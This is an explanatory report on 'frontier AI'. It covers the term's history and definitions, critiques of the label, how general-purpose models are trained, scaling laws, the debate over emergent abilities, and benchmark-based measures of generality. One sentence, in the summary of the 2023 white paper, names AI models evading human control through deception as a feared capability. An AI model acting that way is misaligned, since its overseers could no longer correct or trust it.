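# Frontier AI as a distinct category: how it differs from narrow and conventional AI

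## What does "frontier AI" mean, and where did the term come from?

Companies, researchers and governments use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that run on them. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term entered policy in 2023, largely through people who wanted special rules for such models, and since 2025 legislatures, including California's, have written it into statutes. It has never had a settled definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

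### Models, training and compute

The term "AI" is too broad to be useful for regulation or research. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) shows its range with examples of automated systems that suggest a price, write an email, recommend an employment action, or make a deepfake video. Most of these systems today are built around a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters.

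Training sets those numbers. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for every example in the collection. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the right answer is the token (a word or part of a word) that came next.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months. Lawyers and policymakers care about training compute because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, capabilities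 tend to rise with it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

People use benchmarks to test what a finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Claims that one model leads another are based on the scores.

A model is only the trained network, while a system is the model together with whatever has been built around it. A bank's chat assistant, for example, is a system that combines a model with written instructions to discuss only banking, a connection to account records, some memory of the conversation, and a filter that blocks certain replies. Two systems that share a model can differ a good deal in what they can do, so a rule about models will cover different things from a rule about systems.

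### From one task to many

Conventional AI, or narrow AI, is built, trained and tested for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. A spam filter classifies emails as junk or not junk. A credit-default model uses a borrower's income, debts and repayment record to estimate the probability that the borrower will stop paying. A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. It can beat any human player but cannot sort email, so "narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them.

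A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many different tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper central to the history of the term "frontier AI", Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest a rough test of breadth, which is that the data should cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. CommonCrawl, an enormous collection of web text, passes this test, unlike a set of weather records. Anderljung and colleagues admit that the concept is vague, and perhaps too vague for a regulator to use as it stands.

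The European Union's AI Act uses its own term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Although this term refers to what a model can do and "foundation model" refers to how it was made, in practice they cover mostly the same models.

Frontier AI is a subset of these general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues describe it as having general-purpose functionality and "relatively advanced and novel" capabilities. A chess engine is AI but belongs to neither group, however well it plays. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is still a foundation model but has not been at the frontier for years.

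Artificial general intelligence, a term that the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates to 1997, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This is a fixed level of ability, so people can argue about whether AI has reached it. Frontier AI means the most advanced AI at a given date, so there is always some, whether or not anyone has built a general intelligence.

### How the term took hold

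In October 2023, two weeks before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that ministers had let the industry set the agenda. He also said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for a source. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched dictionaries and news archives for one.

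She found that the phrase was older. The *Oxford English Dictionary* records "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering technology, with a first example from 1955 about guided missiles. "Frontier AI" appeared around 2018, often in Chinese sources. *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and a trade magazine wrote of China "leading the way on frontier AI research such as deep learning". In these uses, "frontier" meant cutting-edge and did not suggest danger.

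Danger became part of the term's meaning in July 2023, with a paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Stilgoe's charge about OpenAI is at most half right for this paper. Four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth did the work while a contractor there. Most of the rest came from universities and policy institutes, with a few from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and other firms. Nerlich notes that the paper also appeared on OpenAI's website at the same time.

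"Frontier AI Regulation" defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Examples of such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and evading human control through deception. The paper argues for a separate category because it sees three problems that ordinary product rules would handle badly: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is available, and a model can spread quickly beyond its developer's control.

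Two choices in this definition have had lasting effects. The first is the word "could", which extends the definition to models that might have dangerous capabilities. In 2023 the same authors judged that no deployed foundation model yet appeared to have capabilities that dangerous, so a definition limited to proven danger would have covered none of them. They reasoned that nobody could predict when such capabilities would arrive, and that regulators would be wise to assume the next generation might have them. Many of the precautions they proposed also apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so a definition that depended on test results would come too late for those precautions.

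The other choice was to exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers deliberately redirected to look for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Their definition excludes this system. They argue that someone who builds a model to find poisons intends or at least foresees the harm, and that more targeted laws should deal with such models. The definition does include a foundation model that somebody could fine-tune (train further on specialised material) into an equally dangerous tool.

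Within three weeks, the industry had a definition that left out danger. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of frontier models. They described these, in the announcement quoted by Nerlich, as large machine-learning models whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this excludes a model that only matches the most advanced one. The Forum has since changed the comparison to models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

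The British government used both kinds of definition in autumn 2023. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the announcement explained the new name with a danger-based definition almost identical to one that Anderljung and two co-authors had used in a July blog post. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a government paper for the summit, gives its "chosen definition" as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition doesn't mention the threat to public safety, though that threat was still the reason for holding the summit. The paper adds that, as of October 2023, the description mainly fitted very large neural networks using the transformer architecture, the design behind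 current language models.

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the summit on 1 November 2023, kept the "match or exceed" formula but widened it to include specific narrow AI that could cause harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had excluded. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies made around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, returned to covering only general-purpose AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports their wording as covering "models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models. The addition of "systems" matters because a company can make a model much more capable without retraining it. The commitments also dropped the word "today's", which is probably an improvement, because a reader could have taken it to mean October 2023 permanently, and the frontier would then by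 now include many ordinary models.

By then the term was widely used. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* takes its definition from the Seoul documents and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had adopted the term.

### Most capable, most dangerous, most compute

"Frontier AI" can therefore mean models that are among the most capable at present, models capable enough to be dangerous, or models that took a great deal of compute to train. Toner and Fist distinguished the first two meanings in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, after a series of expert workshops. They note that "frontier" in ordinary English fits only models at the cutting edge. A category defined by danger keeps every model that ever crossed the threshold, so over time it fills with models far behind the state of the art. They also distinguish a "thin" frontier, limited to models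 with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes some models a little way behind. The Forum's founding wording is thin, and the British wording is slightly thicker. Compute is used because lawmakers need a number. Ravindran and colleagues list it as a separate kind of definition, alongside relative capability and capability plus risk.

The confusion is understandable because the 2023 white paper uses all three meanings. Anderljung and colleagues are concerned with dangerous models, but nobody can observe a model's danger before it exists, so they suggest looking at models that advance the state of the art. That can't be observed in advance either, so they suggest starting with models trained with a very large amount of compute. An appendix suggests 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a possible threshold. In the terms of *Legal Considerations*, compute is a proxy for capability,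 which is itself a proxy for risk. Each step is a reasonable guess, but any one of them could be wrong.

A model can be frontier AI under one definition but not another. Suppose a company releases a language model called Heron, which has the best scores in the world on the main general benchmarks but took only 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train because its engineers found a more efficient method. Heron is frontier AI in the everyday sense, but it falls below a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Before testing, it would also have met the 2023 definition, since a record-breaking model *could* be dangerous. But if the company and some outside experts then test it at length and find that it gives no real help with weapons or cyberattacks, they have good reason to stop classifying it as dangerous.

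Three years later, a dozen newer models beat Heron on every benchmark, so it is no longer at the frontier in the everyday sense. Meanwhile, a small group has fine-tuned it on virology papers, using hardly any additional compute, and the result can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Heron now belongs in the dangerous class, even though it is no longer considered advanced and is still below the compute line. A harmless model can also be above the compute line, for example if a botched training run uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and produces a mediocre model.

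The white paper reports disagreement among its writers about which meaning a regulator should start from. Some preferred to define frontier AI development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities, because a danger-based definition requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Toner and Fist also favor the cutting edge as the most feasible basis, because uncertainty is greatest there and governments most need to see what is happening. This seems right for rules about disclosure and testing. It works less well for rules meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, since a model does not become safer when a more advanced one appears.

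### The objection to the word

Some critics would rather drop the term. Gina Helfrich, of the Centre for Technomoral Futures at the University of Edinburgh, has argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* that it does harm because it flatters the companies that make the models and borrows from colonial history.

"Frontier" is a flattering word in its dictionary sense of pioneering and innovative. An official who announces rules for frontier developers therefore also compliments them, and a company that calls its own product a frontier model is advertising it.

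Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) develops the colonial point at more length. It argues that people in American history used the idea of open terrain to justify land grabs and exploitation, and that the same image can excuse the same conduct in AI. As an example, it cites OpenAI paying dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data. Jacobin ran the same essay, with an introduction charging that the industry's owners have used the frontiersman image to declare themselves accountable to no one.

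The claim that the "frontier" metaphor has made regulators more lenient is plausible, but the essay's examples do not establish it. Vocabulary can influence policy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects evidence that different definitions of AI draw attention to different features and can lead to different conclusions. However, the essay's example of Kenyan wages is an objection to how a company treated workers, and the wages would be just as low whatever the technology was called. In the policy documents of 2023 and 2024, "frontier" mostly identifies the companies that ought to do more testing and disclosure, which is a call for more accountability.

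A related but stronger complaint is that "frontier AI" is hype, a label that pulls attention from actual harms towards hypothetical catastrophe. Ravindran and colleagues report this view, and Stilgoe made much the same complaint in 2023. Toner and Fist, who favour frontier rules, concede part of it. They write that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job displacement do not mainly come from the most advanced systems, and that a government which looked only at the frontier would neglect them. That is a good reason to have other laws as well. Whether the catastrophic risks are imaginary is a separate question that depends on what the models can do, which has changed a great deal since 2023.

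The usual reply to the critics is that lawmakers need some name for the group. *Legal Considerations* argues that if a rule covers only certain products, a company must be able to tell whether its product is one of them, or it will overcomply out of caution or break the rule by accident. This argument supports having a carefully defined category, but not the word "frontier" in particular, and other lawmakers have used different terms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act refers to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk".

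Those names have slants of their own, one towards weapons and the other towards society-wide harm, and neither is a phrase people would use in conversation. "Frontier" is shorter and makes clear that the models it covers change over time. Its main drawback for lawmakers is that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns, and the ordinary meaning of "frontier" is the cutting edge. A legislature that means dangerous models, or expensive ones, has to write that into the definition.

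## How does one model come to do many tasks?

A bank can build a model that only predicts which borrowers will stop paying. The developer of a frontier model instead trains one network on an enormous amount of text before anyone has decided what it will be used for. Users later describe the task they want in ordinary language.

### Building a model for one task

Suppose a bank wants to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default within a year. Its analysts take 100,000 old loans and collect roughly thirty facts about each borrower as of the time of application. *Predicting Bank Loan Default with Extreme Gradient Boosting* (2020) mentions age, monthly income, loan duration and home ownership as typical inputs. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), the number of delinquent credit lines and the ratio of debt to income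 were among the most informative. The analysts then label each loan 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. This labeling takes little work because the bank's records show who paid.

A simple and common method is logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Gradient boosting, one of the methods that did best in the 2025 comparison, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Either method turns thirty numbers into one probability. To get a yes or a no, someone picks a cut-off, such as the 0.5 that *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature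 Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts* (2021) used for companies. The analysts then check the model on loans they kept out of training, and they know exactly what to check because the model does only one thing.

The bank's second task is to search thousands of letters for customers who say they have lost their job, so that staff can offer them help. The default model can't take a letter as input. Even a task with the same thirty inputs, such as predicting who will repay early, would need new labels and another round of training, because the model's weights only capture how the inputs relate to default. Staff would have to read and label a large sample of letters, and the analysts would have to choose a different type of model, train it and test it. Starting from a language model could still require many labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and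 colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, noted that adapting such a model to a new task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of them.

### Pretraining

The first and broadest phase of training a frontier model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in passages of text. GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Training reduces the average loss. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains each next token.

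This one exercise produces many abilities because different passages require different knowledge and skills. A model needs a fact to complete "Water boils at sea level at", some arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum, and some ability to translate to predict an English sentence that follows its French original. Nobody selected these tasks; they are in the data because people write such things down. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered version of the Common Crawl web collection and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

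### Describing the task in the prompt

After pretraining, a user can give the model a task by writing it into the prompt, the text the model continues. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt might contain an instruction, a few solved examples and one unsolved case, and the model continues with an answer. The model's parameters don't change, so the next user can give it a different task.

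GPT-3 was the first widely noticed demonstration that one model could do many tasks. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets without task-specific training. They ran each test in up to three versions. The "zero-shot" version gave only an instruction, the "one-shot" version added a single solved example, and the "few-shot" version added as many as would fit in the model's input, usually 10 to 100.

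On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the largest model got 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. With one example, it matched a system that other researchers had trained for such questions and connected to an index of 21 million documents. On three-digit addition, the largest model got 80.2% right with examples, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got under 10%. Memorised answers can't explain much of the largest model's addition score, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems.

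The most telling tests were artificial. In one, Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It recovered about 8% of the words from an instruction alone and about 67% with examples, which suggests that it picked up much of the task from the prompt. It did poorly on other tasks that look no harder. It almost never reversed a word correctly, and on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, it scored 29.9%, against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model with far fewer parameters. The researchers left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

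An employee at the bank can now write "Does the writer say that they have lost their job? Answer yes or no", add a letter, and get an answer. If the model counts retirement as losing a job, the employee adds a sentence of explanation or a couple of examples to the prompt. The bank still needs a few hundred letters that people have read and labelled, because a general score doesn't measure how many struggling customers this prompt will miss.

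The narrow model would probably do better at the original task, predicting loan defaults, because it was trained on the bank's 100,000 loans. A frontier model will produce a default probability for a borrower described in the prompt, but it was not trained on those loans.

### Post-training

In 2020, users often had to include examples in the prompt to get a model to do a task well. Today they can usually just ask, mainly because of post-training, the further training that developers do after pretraining.

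One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects good responses to many requests and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) describes an early version in which researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. Large models then got better at following instructions for tasks outside the mixture. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse, although a later study achieved the improvement in smaller models with a different design.

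Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers but no example answer to copy. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical academic experiment. It ran for 200 training steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts.

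Developers use mathematics and code so heavily because a computer can score them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such training set was built and scored. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, a program runs the submission and gives it a 1 only if it passes every test case. Science answers can be worded in too many ways for these methods, so a small language model judges whether the response matches the reference answer. The researchers also removed problems that a weak model nearly always solved and problems that a strong model never solved, since neither would teach much. Removing these, along with duplicates and faulty items, cut the set from 685,000 problems to 92,000.

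In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a twelfth of GPT-3's size, and trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.0% to 55.7%.

### Whether training in mathematics carries over

If a developer can automatically score only mathematics and code, how many kinds of task the finished model can do well depends partly on whether training on those subjects improves its performance on others. Huan and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same Qwen model on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

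| Test (% correct) | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

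Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score, while fine-tuning damaged coding, instruction-following and conversation. Some of the gains are probably less impressive than they look. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA in 2020 without examples, under a rule that gives partial credit, so a 2025 model's 10% probably reflects the form of its answers as much as its understanding. The large gain in planning, which both methods produced, could also come partly from learning to answer in the expected format.

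Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a more uneven pattern. They trained Qwen models on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and tested them in six. The models got better at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields. For logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output without running it, they improved meaningfully only after training on that same kind of problem. The researchers propose that pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning brings out ability the models already have. This is plausible, but the study covered only six fields.

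Two studies from 2026 found different effects of mathematics training on a model's other abilities. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics left the coding and general reasoning scores of two small Qwen models the same or slightly better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. The two models are not perfectly comparable, because Google had already post-trained the Gemma model, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained. Even so, the results show that mathematics training does not always make a model better at everything.

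To explain this, the same researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training the Qwen model, and grouped the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Their explanation is that a strategy rewarded during mathematics training helps on other tasks where it works, and hurts where it displaces the approach the task needs. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier samples. These strategies may be new, or they may have been too rare to appear in 16 samples.

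These experiments used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and far less training than a leading company can afford, so they are weak evidence about any particular frontier model. They do suggest that most of a model's breadth comes from pretraining, but that frontier developers should still choose the tasks they want a model to be good at, such as logic or working with tables, and train it on them.

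### Predicting the loss

Developers can predict one important number about a frontier model rather well, so it is partly wrong to say that nobody can foresee what the model will be able to do. Some people think this unpredictability is the deeper difference from conventional AI, and Anderljung and colleagues relied on it in 2023 when they argued for treating frontier models as a separate category.

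That number is the pretraining loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling a model's parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time did not hold it back. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) put parameters and data into one formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that its published constants fitted the data badly, because of rounding and a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their corrected version, with *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens, is roughly

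*L* = 1.82 + 482 / *N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2085 / *D*<sup>0.366</sup>

The 1.82 term is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, since people's choice of words is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.53, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token. Multiplying both quantities by ten takes about a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to 2.13 and raises that probability to about 12%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss only to 1.96. This last figure is well outside the range of the data used to fit the formula, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that such forecasts get worse the further they go beyond the compute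 used in the fitted data.

A developer can therefore roughly predict a planned model's loss, but a user cares whether the model can add, translate or find a bug. The loss is an average over every token in a vast mixture of text, and sums and bug reports make up only a small part of that text. The average can improve steadily while the model's ability at any one task stays flat or jumps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

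Wei and colleagues collected apparent leaps of this kind. They call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> operations or fewer did no better on average than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> did much better.

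Another of their cases is a leap that experts misjudged. In the Word in Context test, a model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the basic design or training method might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with no significant change in design, after about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations.

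Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the leaps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has *k* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *q*. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent, accuracy is roughly *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. For five tokens, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 takes accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Both scores reflect the same improvement in *q*, but on a chart of accuracy the small model looks incapable and the large one seems to have suddenly learned to add.

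"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden jump in ability at larger model sizes became a gradual improvement. When the paper kept the strict all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. It also examined the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

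Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and reported that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while accuracy was still near chance. They doubted that scoring was the full explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, and that scoring the probability given to each option removed the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models.

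Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation holds for a large share of the published examples of emergent abilities, but it doesn't seem to hold for all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied two probability-based scores to MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval. Performance still stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then began to rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes inside small models under continuous measures.

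*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail test but gradual on a finer one. Pass or fail is often the right test for a user, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is wrong and a program that almost compiles does not run. The finer score is useful to a forecaster because it can reveal progress before the user sees any, provided someone is measuring it.

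According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues hold a different deflationary view, that supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. This may well explain where the abilities come from, but developers could not use it to predict how well the combination will work on a given task in the next model.

### Forecasting performance on a task

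Researchers have since tried to make the forecasts directly, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, choosing a better metric removes some but not all of this irregularity.

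Differences in pretraining data are one reason two models with the same compute can perform differently on a task, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that even models with almost identical loss can perform substantially differently. Loss is a much better guide to performance when the data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work in which loss tracked ability across changes in model size, design and how the text was split into tokens. This helps a company compare versions of its own model, but it doesn't help an outsider who knows only how much compute went into another company's model.

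Forecasters can also use more information than a model's average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes predicting a model's later accuracy on a task from its loss on individual tokens and its past scores on that task. Methods like this should improve, but post-training happens after the pretraining loss is known and adds more uncertainty. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of reinforcement learning to predict the later part, and found that the predictions' reliability depended on the training problems and the field tested.

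All of these methods predict the score on a test that already exists. The bank's analysts had their test before they had a model, because they chose the task first. A frontier developer could write thousands of tests and still miss something users will try in the first week, even if every ability improved smoothly. This kind of unpredictability separates frontier models from a credit-default model, but it applies equally to older and weaker foundation models. GPT-3's developers, for example, had to invent a test to learn that the model could unscramble words.

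## How general are frontier models, and how is generality measured?

Nobody can test a model on everything its users might try, so researchers judge how general it is from its scores on the benchmarks they have. By this measure, frontier models are very general. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the subjects have little in common, and a single number for each model predicts much of its performance across benchmarks. The same models look less general when their performance is compared with that of a well-educated adult or of software built for one job.

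### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how about fifteen benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

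Conventional AI would not produce this pattern, because a chess engine or a spam filter would do well on one test and score nothing on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904, when he found that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. He proposed that a common factor, which he called general intelligence, explained the scores.

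### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, and sometimes a few months, because the best models come to score close to 100% and the test no longer separates them. Old and new models have therefore often been tested on different benchmarks, which makes them hard to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced a way to put models on one scale, which Epoch now publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind funded the study, and two of the five researchers work there.

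Their method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

This is the same S-shaped curve that turned a borrower's details into a probability of default. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point.

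Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for odd datasets, has a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, so for ARC-AGI the exponent is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.966</sup>), or 72%. The same sum for three models gives:

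| Model | Capability | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 97% | 80% |

ARC-AGI separates the first two models sharply, more so than WeirdML does, but WeirdML will stay useful for longer because ARC-AGI has little room left to measure anything better than the third model.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so a computer estimates them together. It starts every model at the same capability and every benchmark at the same difficulty, then adjusts all the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. Overlap between the tests that different models took makes up for the missing scores. If one model has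 taken an easy and a medium test, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links all three. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates or training compute.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The current version of the index covers 41 benchmarks, by Epoch's count, and gives a range of plausible scores for every model except those two.

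### How much one number explains

The predictions of Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method predicts scores, because the researchers had estimated the curves from the same scores.

Ho and colleagues also tried a harder check, using a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues worked out the relation between capability and time horizon from about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Capability accounted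 for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Most single benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the same data. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The equivalent figure for human test batteries is typically 40 to 60%. Burnham's figure is lower than the 71% and 81% partly because he left out benchmarks older than 2023, on which early and recent models' scores differ most, and did not fit a separate curve to each test.

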